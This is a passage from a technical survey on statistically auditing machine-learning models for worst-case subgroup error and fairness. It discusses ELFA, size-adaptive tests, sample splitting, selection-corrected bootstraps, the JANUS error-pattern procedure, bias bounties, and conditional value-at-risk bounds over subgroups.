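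ELFA is poorly suited to overlapping families because its theorem requires that the equations for the subgroups not be redundant. Suppose the family contains women, older women and younger women, and no subgroup has any disparity. The equation for women is then the sum of the equations for older and younger women, so the condition fails. Most intersectional families contain subgroups related in this way. The 1,275 intervals do too, because each long interval is made up of shorter ones.

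The joint region also gives loose lower bounds on the worst-case error. For ten disjoint subgroups in a large sample, the lower bounds from the 95% region are about 4.3 standard errors below the observed rates, compared with 2.6 for Bonferroni. And if the model makes no mistakes on a subgroup's members in the sample, no positive weights can reproduce an error rate above zero, so the region for that subgroup contains only 0%, whereas the exact 95% upper bound for a subgroup with 20 members and no mistakes is 13.9%.

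Another problem is that the chi-squared result can fail when the auditor estimates the target from the same sample, although Tang and colleagues state that it still holds. Suppose the only subgroup is the whole population and the target is the population's average loss. The estimated disparity is then zero in every sample, so the test statistic for the true disparity is also always zero and cannot follow a chi-squared distribution. They treat the error in the estimated target as negligible in their proof, but that error shrinks at the same rate as the error in a subgroup's average.

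This affects ELFA's analysis of COMPAS. ELFA reports a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points for the racial difference in how often a high-risk label was correct, based on 2,174 defendants. If roughly 60% of them reoffended, the standard formula for comparing two groups gives an interval at least 8 points wide, however the defendants are divided between the groups. ELFA's interval is only 4 points wide, and an 8-point interval around the same estimate would include zero.

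ELFA also flagged African-American men under 25, because a high-risk label was right more often for them than for white defendants, by more than the one-point tolerance. The analysis measured the share of those labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend, though the paper's abstract calls this the "positive prediction rate", which normally means the share of a group that received the label.

### A certificate issued when a test finds nothing

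Tang and colleagues use "certification" differently from Cherian and Candès. In Cherian and Candès, the null hypothesis is that a subgroup misses the required standard, and the auditor certifies the subgroup only after rejecting that hypothesis. ELFA's null hypothesis is that every disparity is exactly zero, and the algorithm returns "Model fairness certified" if the p-value is at or above 0.05.

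But failing to find a problem doesn't prove that there is none. If a single subgroup has a known target of 14% and a true error of 20%, the auditor would certify the model in about four audits out of five when the sample contains 50 members of the subgroup, and in slightly less than half when it contains 200.

The developer of a biased model is therefore more likely to get a certificate if the audit is small. But with enough data, the test will reject any model whose disparity is not exactly zero, even a nearly fair one with a disparity of a tenth of a percentage point.

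The confidence region could support a certificate if its coverage were reliable and the auditor followed Huang and Hooker's rule, passing the model only if the whole region lay within a tolerance chosen in advance.

### Size-adaptive tests and very small subgroups

Cherian and Candès's bounds are too wide to be useful for very small subgroups. Intersections of several attributes produce many of these, so *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying fairness across them as a statistical challenge as well as a moral one. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the statistical challenge with a procedure whose method depends on the amount of data.

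Their main measure is statistical parity, the difference between the rate of favourable decisions inside a subgroup and the rate outside it. They sort people into four cells by whether the decision was favourable and whether the person is in the subgroup. If every cell has at least 30 people, they use a Wald test, which divides the observed difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Otherwise, they start from a flat Bayesian prior, which treats all combinations of the four cell probabilities as equally plausible, and update it with the observed counts. They then draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculate the difference for each. The middle 95% of these differences form a credible interval, and they report a violation if it excludes zero.

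The following intervals, in percentage points, are for a model that predicts whether people in a US census dataset earn more than $50,000. They show why the small subgroups need separate treatment.

| Subgroup | Members in the sample | Wald interval | Ordinary bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
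| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

Both people in the first row received the same prediction, so the estimated variance within the subgroup is zero and the Wald interval is far too narrow. The ordinary bootstrap fails in the same way, because every resample of two identical results is the same. Cherian and Candès's method avoids this false precision by taking one critical value from the whole family and widening the margin sharply for subgroups below p\*.

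Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a subgroup is too small for any result to count as a violation. If 90% of all decisions are unfavourable, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, before the procedure can detect a disadvantage. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range of sizes below such a limit a "no-power zone". This range is useful to know before an audit, because finding no violation within it gives no information about the model. The procedure reports such results as "No statistically significant violation", which is more careful than ELFA's wording.

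Ferrara and colleagues describe the credible intervals in their abstract as "calibrated for any sample size", but they report no measurements of the intervals' coverage and no running times. They do test the switching point of 30. On the census data, total violations across all subgroups and 20 random splits fell from 1,159 with a switching point of 1 to 1,097 with 20, and hardly changed after that.

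A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior is right. This probability is an average over the values the prior allows, so coverage at any one true value can be higher or lower. Suppose 30% of decisions in a large population are unfavourable and a subgroup of ten people gets the same treatment as everyone else. With the flat prior, the procedure reports a violation if six or more of the ten decisions are unfavourable, or if none are. Under the binomial distribution, this happens 7.6% of the time, not 5%. If half of all decisions are unfavourable, the procedure reports a false violation 2.1% of the time.

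The prior also strongly affects the result when there is little data. For the subgroup of two people, the flat prior gives an upper limit of 48.8 points, while priors based on the training data lower it to between 0 and 3.7 points, depending on their strength. An auditor and a developer who chose different priors could therefore reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Finally, the intervals are not simultaneously valid. Ferrara and colleagues test each subgroup separately at the 5% level, with either the Wald or the Bayesian version, and don't correct for the number of tests. The most extreme limit is therefore not a 95% bound on the worst case. For a small subgroup on a fixed list, the exact binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction does provide that guarantee, and it needs no prior.

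## Searching for a bad subgroup and testing it on fresh data

The Bonferroni and bootstrap bounds make an auditor pay, in wider margins, for every subgroup that might have come out worst. An auditor who tests only one subgroup avoids that cost, as long as the data used to choose the subgroup play no part in the test. Sample splitting makes this possible:

1. Divide the audit sample at random into a search half and a holdout set.
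2. Search the first half, by any method, for a subgroup with a high error rate.
3. Freeze one subgroup by writing down its exact membership rule, including any cut-offs.
4. Count the model's mistakes among that subgroup's members in the holdout set, and compute an ordinary 95% lower bound.

The subgroup can come from a decision tree, a clustering algorithm, a language model's suggestion or a hunch. The search needs no statistical guarantee of its own.

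### Why the bound covers the worst case

Write H for the frozen subgroup and L for its lower bound. Whatever the search half contained, H is fixed before the auditor opens the holdout set, and the members of H in that set are a fresh random sample of the subgroup. The ordinary bound is therefore correct with probability at least 95% for every possible search half, and so also overall. As with any subgroup chosen in advance, the error of H can't exceed the family's worst-case error:

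L ≤ e(H) ≤ max e(G).

The first inequality holds with at least 95% probability, and the second always holds. The family consists of every subgroup the search could have returned. It can be infinite and doesn't need a finite VC dimension.

That freedom has a practical limit, because a flexible search might return a rule that picks out exactly the cases the model got wrong in the search half. Such a rule may match almost no cases in the holdout set, and if it matches none, the lower bound is zero.

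The proof also fails if the auditor adjusts the rule after seeing the holdout results, or tries many random splits and reports the best one. An auditor who tests several frozen subgroups needs a Bonferroni correction only for the number tested, such as three, even if the search covered a million.

Clinical statisticians use the same method to find patients who respond unusually to a treatment. Kuriabov, Tong and Li (2026), in *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference*, build a decision tree with the help of a black-box model and synthetic data. Both could bias an estimate made on the patients used to build the tree. They therefore do all of the building on one sample and compute confidence intervals for the tree's subgroups on a held-out sample, so the intervals keep their stated confidence level however the tree was built.

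### What halving the data costs

In the running audit, each of the twenty subgroups has 50 items, so a split leaves 25 for the search and 25 for the holdout set. The subgroup with 15 mistakes in 50 had a Bonferroni bound of 13.9%. If seven of those mistakes fall in the holdout set, the ordinary bound from 7 in 25 is also 13.9%. If eight do, the bound is 17.0%, which is enough to prove a failure against a limit of 15%. But because of the winner's curse, the auditor should expect fewer mistakes in the holdout set than in the search half.

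In large samples, halving the data widens the margin by a factor of about 1.41, regardless of how many subgroups the search covered. The Bonferroni correction widens it by a factor that grows with the number of subgroups, from 1.41 for five to 1.71 for twenty and 2.37 for a thousand. With more than five subgroups, splitting the data gives the tighter bound if the search picks the right one.

With 25 items per subgroup it often doesn't. Suppose one subgroup has a true error of 30% and all the others 10%, and the auditor freezes whichever has the most mistakes in the search half, breaking ties at random. The binomial distribution gives these chances of proving that some subgroup's error exceeds 15%:

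| Subgroups, 50 items each | Bonferroni, all the data | Search picks the bad subgroup | Split sample proves the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% | 77% | 37% |
| 100 | 22% | 58% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 34% | 17% |

Even when the search succeeds, the test proves the failure only 49% of the time, because it needs eight mistakes in 25. Bonferroni is the better choice for the list of twenty, but splitting is better for the longer lists and is the only one of the two that works when the auditor can't write the list down. The auditor can also divide the sample unequally. A larger holdout set gives a tighter bound on whatever the search finds, but leaves less data for the search.

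### Guo and He's correction

Guo and He (2021), in *Inference on Selected Subgroups in Clinical Trials*, use all the data for both search and inference. Their motivating case is MONET1, a trial of the drug motesanib in lung-cancer patients. The drug failed overall but seemed to help East Asian patients, with a hazard ratio of 0.669 (below 1 favours the drug) and a p-value of 0.022. The developer then ran a new trial in East Asian patients, which failed.

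The ordinary bootstrap misestimates the bias in the highest observed error rate, so it does not reliably correct it. Suppose all twenty subgroups have a true error of 10% and their observed rates run from 4% to 18%. The bootstrap resamples as if those observed rates were the true ones. Only a few subgroups then have rates close to 18%, whereas in the real audit all twenty had the same true rate. The bootstrap therefore underestimates how much selecting the highest of the twenty rates inflated the result.

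Guo and He move the losing subgroups closer to the winner before looking for the maximum. Write M for the highest observed rate, n for the total sample size and r for a tuning constant between 0 and 0.5. The procedure, written for error rates, is:

1. For each subgroup, calculate d(G) = (1 − n^(r − 0.5)) × (M − ê(G)).
2. Draw a bootstrap resample and calculate its error rates, e\*(G).
3. Record the largest value of e\*(G) + d(G), minus M.
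4. Repeat many times and let c be the 95th percentile of the recorded values. The lower bound is M − c.

Adding d(G) multiplies each subgroup's gap from the winner by n^(r − 0.5). With 1,000 items and r = 1/12, a gap of ten points shrinks to about 0.6 points. Gaps that come only from noise become negligible, so subgroups with equal true rates are treated as nearly tied. As the sample grows, a real gap also shrinks, but more slowly than the sampling noise, so a subgroup that is truly better than the worst eventually stops being a candidate for the worst.

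In the running audit, suppose the worst-looking subgroup has 15 mistakes in 50 items and each of the others has five. With r = 1/12 and 50 items resampled from each subgroup, this procedure gives a lower bound of about 17%. The exact bound is 19.5% without a correction and 13.9% with Bonferroni. The procedure improves on Bonferroni partly because it bounds only the worst-looking subgroup, whereas Cherian and Candès's bootstrap gives a valid bound for every subgroup.

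Guo and He prove that coverage converges to exactly 95% as the sample grows, both for the highest true value in the family of subgroups and for the true value of the selected subgroup. For a predefined list, they assume that the number of subgroups stays fixed, that each subgroup's share of the sample doesn't shrink to zero, and that the estimates are approximately jointly normal. Another theorem covers some infinite families, such as "everyone below age c".

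In Guo and He's simulations with ten subgroups of about 200 patients and no treatment effect in any of them, the uncorrected 95% bound was right 59% of the time. The corrected bound was right 94% of the time with r = 1/12 but only 87% with r = 1/3, and an automatic method for choosing r reached 93%. Because the MONET1 data are proprietary, they also analysed a synthetic trial built to resemble MONET1. The 95% upper limit on the hazard ratio there was 0.894 if the East Asian group had been the better of two candidates and 1.012 if it had been the best of eight, so the apparent benefit was significant only in the first case. The published analysis doesn't give the number of subgroups the investigators had considered.

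In October 2026, León and Anderson replicated several of these simulations in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*. In the most detailed replication, each simulated trial had 400 patients and about 151 nested candidate subgroups, each consisting of everyone below some cut-off. Across six true effect sizes, with 2,000 trials for each, uncorrected 95% bounds were right in 86.6% to 91.8% of trials, and Guo and He's corrected bounds were right in 95.2% to 97.2%. The uncorrected bounds did better here than with ten separate subgroups because nested subgroups share most of their members. León and Anderson calculated that choosing among the nested candidates was roughly equivalent to choosing among two independent ones. Across all sixteen settings they replicated, including those with separate subgroups, the corrected bounds were right in 94.5%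 to 97.2% of trials.

### What carries over to error rates

The theory for clinical trials applies directly to error rates, because Guo and He allow the quantity of interest to be "a simple mean". The auditor looks for the subgroup with the highest error instead of the largest treatment benefit.

The simulation evidence applies less well here because it concerns hazard ratios, and even the smallest candidate in the nested design had about 150 patients. An error rate computed from 50 items can take only 51 values, and its distribution is noticeably skewed when mistakes are rare. If a subgroup has no observed mistakes, the bootstrap also treats its error rate as known to be zero. An exact bound is safer for subgroups that small.

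The auditor must also fix the family of subgroups before seeing the outcomes. León and Anderson's *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) separates two cases. If the candidates come from a fixed list of cut-offs, each resample selects from the same candidates. If a model proposes the candidates from the outcomes, a new resample may produce different ones, and a bootstrap that regenerates them addresses a different question. The paper's correction for this second case treats the proposed candidates as given and doesn't account for others that might have been proposed. A split sample is therefore safer when the subgroups come from a clustering algorithm or a language model that has seen the audited model's mistakes.

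### JANUS and its holdout check

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces JANUS, a procedure for deciding which error patterns in a language model's answers are worth reporting. It follows the outline of a split-sample test except in the last step. The auditor starts with a list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether the input is long. For each property, the "lift" is the error rate on questions that have it minus the error rate on questions that don't.

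In the search half, the auditor creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the questions. A decoy keeps the original group sizes but has no real connection to the errors, so its lift shows what chance can produce. For a proposed threshold, the auditor estimates the share of false findings as

(number of real properties × share of decoys that pass) / number of real properties that pass,

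and uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. A property that passes goes to the holdout set. The auditor reports it if both groups have enough questions there, the lift has the same sign as before, and its size is at least ten percentage points.

The main experiment used 160 questions that Repantis and colleagues wrote for it. Each asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a document made of linked tables. In half the questions, the model had to go from a project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, then to the code. In the other half, it could go straight from the project to the code. The list contained five basic properties and five combinations of them. The model got 58 questions wrong, with an error rate of 65% on the long chains and 7.5% on the short ones. In several errors, it returned the vendor or subsidiary key instead of the final code.

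With 80 questions in each half and 200 decoys, six properties passed both stages:

| Property | Lift in the search half | Lift in the holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable rows | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | +27 | +30 |
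| Needed rows late in the tables | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six involve long chains, so they are closer to one finding than to five. The three largest lifts all shrank in the holdout set, as expected from the winner's curse, while the others grew. The experiment checks that the procedure can recover a large difficulty planted on purpose, but doesn't show that it can discover an unknown one.

Repantis and colleagues then applied the procedure to samples from two public benchmarks. On 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model made 66 errors, and none of seven properties passed the first stage. On 115 of the shorter questions from LongBench v2, a test of long-document reasoning, the model made 59 errors, and none of 41 properties passed.

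They compared these results with those of SliceLine, an algorithm published in 2021 that uses linear algebra to search quickly through combinations of properties for groups with high error. SliceLine found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. One of the LongBench groups contained questions with a short context, much overlap between question and context, and few named entities. These rates come from the same data that SliceLine searched, so they can't serve as estimates of the groups' true error. The JANUS results don't refute them either, because JANUS tested different candidates, mostly single properties, and never tested SliceLine's groups on held-out questions.

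In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, with a different split, a pattern did shrink on fresh data. Questions dense with named entities had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the rest in the search half, but the difference was five points in the holdout set.

Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern found had to be false. They measured power in separate simulations with one real pattern among otherwise irrelevant properties.

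| Setting | Any false pattern passes the first stage | Any false pattern reported | Same, with Benjamini–Hochberg as first stage | Chance of reporting a real 15-point difference | Real difference needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 controlled questions | 11.0% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

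The holdout check removed most of the false patterns. The figure for LongBench v2 is high partly because the test used only 100 decoys for 41 properties. In a rerun with 1,000 decoys, the chance of a false report fell from 8.4% to 3.7%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found the same six properties in the controlled questions and none in the benchmarks, with fewer false reports. These experiments therefore give an auditor no reason to prefer decoys to an established test.

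Finding nothing on MuSiQue and LongBench v2 is weak evidence that the model's errors there have no pattern, because the audits had low power. At least nine audits out of ten would have failed to report a property that raised the error rate by 15 points.

The JANUS rule does not give a confidence bound, and Repantis and colleagues say that it is neither a significance test nor a guarantee that the true difference is at least ten points. Suppose a property has no effect and splits 80 holdout questions into two groups of 40, each with a true error rate of 40%. The observed difference between the groups has a standard error of about 11 points, so it will be at least ten points in the required direction about one time in five. The lift also compares a subgroup's error with the error on the rest, so it does not measure the subgroup's own error. An auditor who has frozen one property could get a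 valid lower bound on that error from the same holdout questions by counting the mistakes in the subgroup and applying the exact method.

### Bias bounties and a reusable holdout set

A holdout set normally supports one round of testing. If outsiders keep submitting subgroups and learning the results, their later submissions can overfit to chance features of the data, even if they never see it. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) shows how to reuse one holdout set safely for a public competition modelled on the rewards software companies pay for reports of security bugs.

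Each participant submits a subgroup together with a model that does better on it. The second requirement separates failures that someone can fix from cases that are hard for any model, such as photographs of partly hidden faces. The organizer scores the submission on the holdout set by

(share of people in the subgroup) × (reduction in error on the subgroup),

and accepts it if the score is at least three quarters of a chosen target ε. The participant learns only whether the organizer accepted the claim. After an acceptance, the organizer routes members of that subgroup to the submitted model and everyone else to the old one. Tosh and Hsu independently proposed the same update.

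The guarantee rests on a limit of 2/ε accepted claims. Participants can adapt to the holdout data only through the sequence of yes and no answers. With U submissions and no limit, there could be 2^U such sequences. With at most 2/ε acceptances, there are no more than about U^(2/ε), few enough for a Bonferroni argument to cover every submission that anyone could make in response to any of them. If the holdout set has at least

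65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted claim has a true score of at least ε/2, and every rejected claim has a true score below ε. The limit doesn't end a valid competition early. Each accepted claim lowers the overall error by at least ε/2, and the overall error can't fall below zero.

An accepted claim implies a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a new model can't reduce the error on a subgroup by more than the original model's error there. With ε = 0.05, an accepted subgroup that makes up 10% of the population must have had an error of at least 25%. But the theorem requires about 5.5 million holdout examples for 1,000 submissions at 95% confidence. A million submissions would raise that only to about 9.1 million, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Reducing ε to 0.01, to reward finding smaller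 failures, would multiply the requirement by 125. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding random noise to the scores would reduce the requirement by a factor of about √(1/ε), which is 4.5 for ε = 0.05.

The score also leaves out some failures that an auditor would care about. A subgroup with a 60% error rate adds nothing to the score if no participant can build a better model for it. And since the holdout set comes from the same source as the rest of the data, a competition can't expose failures on people whom the data collection missed. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that if a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, that is a reason to collect better data on the group.

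### How hard the search can be

A computer can check twenty subgroups, or 1,275 intervals, one by one, but subgroups defined by combinations of attributes soon become too numerous to check this way. If a rule can require each yes/no attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, ten attributes give 59,049 rules and thirty give about 200 trillion. The auditor then needs an algorithm that finds the worst subgroup without trying them all.

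Kearns and colleagues proved that this problem is equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding the best-fitting rule in a given class when no rule fits perfectly. If each audit example is labeled "model wrong" or "model right", a subgroup that holds many of the mistakes and few of the correct answers is a rule that predicts the label well. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can find the best-fitting rule for arbitrary data, except in very simple classes. The sample may contain enough information to identify the worst subgroup, but extracting it could take too much computing time.

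Real data might be easier to audit than the worst case. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) studies features that follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution and subgroups called halfspaces, each containing everyone whose weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. It measures statistical parity relative to the whole population, weighted by the subgroup's share of the population, as in Kearns and colleagues' work. The paper shows that among subgroups of a fixed size, this measure varies linearly with how often the decision and subgroup membership agree. That turns the audit into a learning problem without changing the distribution of the data, which Kearns and colleagues' more general argument could not ensure. The same relationship would hold for mistakes in place of positive decisions, but the paper's results are for parity.

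Their positive result is an algorithm for homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. It comes within any chosen distance of the largest disparity among these halfspaces, and for a fixed distance its running time is polynomial in the number of features. But every such halfspace contains exactly half of a Gaussian population centred at zero, so the algorithm can't search for a failure confined to a small group.

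If the boundary can lie anywhere, the problem is intractable, assuming that learning with errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. Hsu and colleagues construct a population in which positive and negative decisions alternate in thin stripes along a secret direction. A halfspace whose boundary falls in the right place along that direction has a measurable disparity. But without the secret direction, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish this population from one whose decisions are coin flips, for which every halfspace is perfectly fair. An auditor therefore can't efficiently determine whether an unfair halfspace exists, let alone find it.

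In practice, auditors use heuristics. Hsu and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on subgroup fairness used linear regression in place of the ideal search, which is not guaranteed to find the worst subgroup. Commercial optimization software often works well, but rounding errors or its shortcuts can cause it to wrongly report that no solution exists.

A lower bound on the worst-case error stays valid even if a heuristic search picks the wrong subgroup. If the worst subgroup has an error of 40% and the search picks one with 22%, the lower bound will usually be below 22%, and therefore below 40%. A better search, or an audit that chooses new cases as it goes, might raise the bound. An upper bound on the frozen subgroup's error may not be an upper bound on the worst-case error, because the search may have missed the subgroup with 40%.

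## Bounding the error over every subgroup above a given size

An auditor can make a claim about every sufficiently large subgroup without naming any of them. Such a claim covers subgroups that a fixed list omits, and any worse subgroup that a search may miss by settling on one. The auditor chooses the attributes Z that may define a subgroup and a minimum mass α, which here is a share of the population, not an error probability. If Z consists of age, sex and income and α is 10%, the claim covers women over 60, provided they make up at least a tenth of the population. It also covers any union of separate age and income groups that together make up at least a tenth.

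With a continuous attribute such as income, the family of all subgroups above a given size is infinite and has infinite VC dimension, so neither a Bonferroni correction nor VC theory gives a bound. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the fact that the worst-case error over such a family has a simple form.

### The worst α share of the population

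Write μ(z) for the model's error rate among people whose attributes equal z. This is the conditional risk, and a subgroup's error is the average of μ(Z) over its members. To make that average as high as possible, take people in order of their risk, highest first, until the group contains a share α of the population. Swapping a member for someone outside can't raise the average, and neither can enlarging the group, because everyone left out has a risk no higher than anyone already in. The worst-case error is therefore

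W(α) = the average of μ(Z) over the share α of the population with the highest μ(Z).

In finance, the same kind of average, taken over the worst 5% of investment outcomes for example, is the conditional value-at-risk.

Suppose Z sorts people into three cells. The model's error is 40% in cell A (5% of the population), 20% in cell B (15%), and 5% in cell C (80%). The worst tenth of the population consists of all of A and a third of B, so its error is (5 × 40% + 5 × 20%) / 10 = 30%.

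| Minimum mass α | Worst-case error W(α) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 100% | 9% |

The 30% figure relies on splitting cell B at random, which Li and colleagues' definition allows. If subgroups had to consist of whole cells, the worst one with a mass of at least 10% would be A and B combined, with an error of 25%. The difference disappears when Z contains a continuous attribute, since the auditor can then cut the population at any point.

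A second formula turns the search over infinitely many subgroups into a search for one number. Take any cut-off η, and write (x)+ for x if it is positive and zero otherwise. For every subgroup G in the family,

e(G) = η + (average of μ(Z) − η over G) ≤ η + E[ (μ(Z) − η)+ ] / α.

The inequality holds because replacing negative terms by zero can only raise the sum, extending the sum from G to everyone adds nothing negative, and G has a mass of at least α. Each η therefore gives a ceiling on the worst-case error, and the lowest ceiling is exact:

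W(α) = min over η of { η + E[ (μ(Z) − η)+ ] / α }.

The minimum in this dual formula occurs at the risk that separates the worst α share from the rest. In the example with α = 10%, that risk is η = 20%, and the formula gives 20% + (0.05 × 0.20) / 0.10 = 30%. Setting η to either 10% or 40% would give 40%.

### The smallest subgroup size with acceptable error

An auditor who has trouble choosing α can set a limit on the tolerable error instead. Li and colleagues define α\* as the smallest α for which W(α) is within that limit. In the example, a limit of 15% gives an α\* of 40%, so subgroups containing almost 40% of the population can exceed the limit, although the overall error is only 9%. A smaller α\* is better because it means that only small subgroups can exceed the limit.

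They call α\* a "certificate of robustness". Since W(α) never rises as α grows, bisection can find the crossing point. But α\* depends on the true μ, which the auditor has to estimate.

### Estimating the tail

An audit sample shows whether the model was right or wrong on each example, but not the risk μ(Z) behind the result. Averaging the worst tenth of the observed losses would not work. If the model was wrong on 10% of the sample, the worst tenth would consist entirely of mistakes and the average would be 100%, whatever the true risks were. The procedure in Li and colleagues therefore learns μ first:

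1. Divide the audit sample into several folds, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, train any machine-learning method to predict the loss from Z. Call the result μ̂.
3. Find the cut-off that μ̂ exceeds for a share α of people. This step needs only values of Z, so unlabelled records will do.
4. On the fold set aside, apply the dual formula to μ̂.
5. Add a correction, which is the sum of (observed loss − μ̂) over the examples above the cut-off, divided by α times the size of the fold.
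6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results.

An earlier conference version of the paper used only the uncorrected estimate in step 4, which is affected by every error in μ̂. If μ̂ averages 26% over the selected tenth but the model is wrong on 29% of those examples, the correction adds three percentage points. When exactly a share α of the fold lies above the cut-off, the predictions cancel and the corrected estimate is the observed error rate among the selected examples.

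The remaining error comes from selecting the wrong people. When μ̂ is off by at most two points, the procedure can wrongly include or exclude only people whose risks are within about two points of the cut-off. Each swap adds little error because the people swapped have similar risks. The remaining error is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the error in μ̂.

Li and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, centred on W(α). The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and for a given spread of losses its width depends mainly on the number of examples in the tail, about αn. The theorem requires losses with bounded variance, which the 0-1 loss has. The largest error in μ̂ and the error in the cut-off must both shrink faster than n^(−1/3). This rate is slower than the usual n^(−1/2), so flexible learning methods can meet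 it, but μ̂ must still fit well everywhere.

The theorem also requires μ(Z) to vary smoothly around the cut-off, with no block of people sharing exactly the same risk. The three-cell example breaks this condition, as does any Z made only of categories. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) proposes a similar estimator and handles ties by adding a tiny random number to each predicted risk. This changes the target by no more than the largest number added.

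### The dispute over the correction

Subbaswamy and colleagues also learn μ on some folds and correct it on another, but they reuse the cut-off η from the training folds instead of minimizing over it again. Li and colleagues object that this makes η a second estimated quantity that needs its own correction. They conclude that the estimator "does not appear debiased", that the proof of its main property is incorrect, and that the theorem on its large-sample behaviour is therefore wrong. For example, they say the proof cites Danskin's theorem, a result about minimized functions, for a formula that contains no minimization.

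The complaint about the citation is fair, but the estimator itself seems to survive. If μ is known, its expected value at a cut-off η is

η + E[ (μ(Z) − η)+ ] / α,

which is the curve that the dual formula minimizes. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so a small error in η has almost no effect. Suppose that risks are spread evenly between 0% and 20% and α is 10%. The right cut-off is 18%, and W(α) is 19%. A cut-off of 17% gives 19.25%, and one of 17.5% gives 19.06%, so halving the error in η reduces its effect to a quarter. A small error in μ̂ has a similarly small effect, for the reason given above. No separate correction for η is needed as long as μ(Z) varies smoothly near the cut-off, which both papers assume or arrange.

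The choice between the two estimators also matters little in practice. If exactly a fraction α of the held-out examples lies above the carried-over cut-off, both equal the observed error rate among those examples. The paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues predates the criticism, so it doesn't address it.

### What a badly learned risk function can still prove

Both estimators measure the error in a region chosen using μ̂. If μ̂ is badly wrong, the region is not the worst one and the estimate is too low. An auditor can still prove a failure by measuring the error in that region on fresh data, as in a split-sample test, provided the region's mass is at least α.

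In the three-cell example, suppose that μ̂ misses cell A and selects two-thirds of cell B. This region contains a tenth of the population and has a true error of 20%. The auditor scores 2,000 fresh examples, of which 200 fall in the region, and finds 40 mistakes among those 200. The exact 95% lower bound is about 15.4%. This is far below the true worst-case error of 30%, but it is correct and enough to show with 95% confidence that the worst-case error exceeds a limit of 15%.

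The upper bound from the same 40 mistakes is about 25.2%. That is too low to be an upper bound on W(α), and more data would make it worse by bringing it closer to 20%.

The auditor has to check the region's mass, preferably on a large set of unlabelled records. A region whose mass m is slightly below α is still usable. The auditor can enlarge it to mass α, assume the model makes no mistakes on the added people, and multiply the region's lower bound by m/α. If α is 10% and m is 8%, a bound of 15.4% becomes 12.3%.

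The upper bound cannot be fixed in a similar way. Suppose Z includes exact income, so no two people in the sample share a value. One model is wrong 9% of the time at every income. Another is always wrong for 9% of people, whose incomes are scattered finely among everyone else's, and always right for the rest. Samples from the two would look alike, but W(10%) is 9% for the first model and 90% for the second. Only an assumption about μ, for example that it changes gradually with income, can rule out the second model.

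That assumption reappears in the finite-sample guarantees. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error that works even with deep networks, and say that it yields a valid upper confidence bound. But one of its terms is the distance between the true μ and the best function that the learning method can represent, which the auditor can't observe. Another is

(2C/α) × ( 2K ln(2/δ) / n )^(1/4)

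for K folds and a loss between 0 and 1, with a constant C whose value the theorem doesn't give. Even if C were 1, bringing this term down to ten percentage points for α = 10%, with two folds and 95% confidence, would take about 30 billion examples.

The same asymmetry applies to α\*. A lower bound on W(10%) that exceeds the limit proves that α\* is above 10%. To show that α\* is at most 10%, the auditor needs an upper bound on W(10%), which requires a well-learned μ.

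### Experiments on drug doses, satellite images and sepsis

Li and colleagues mainly use the estimate to compare models. In one experiment, they compared four models, from linear regression to random forests, for predicting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. The data covered 4,788 patients, and the loss was squared error in the square root of the dose. Z contained every recorded feature, including genetic markers. The linear model did about as well as the others for every subgroup size, even at α = 5%. All four did badly in the tail, where the loss was up to six times the average. Average loss alone would have shown that the linear model was competitive, but not that every model might serve some patients poorly.

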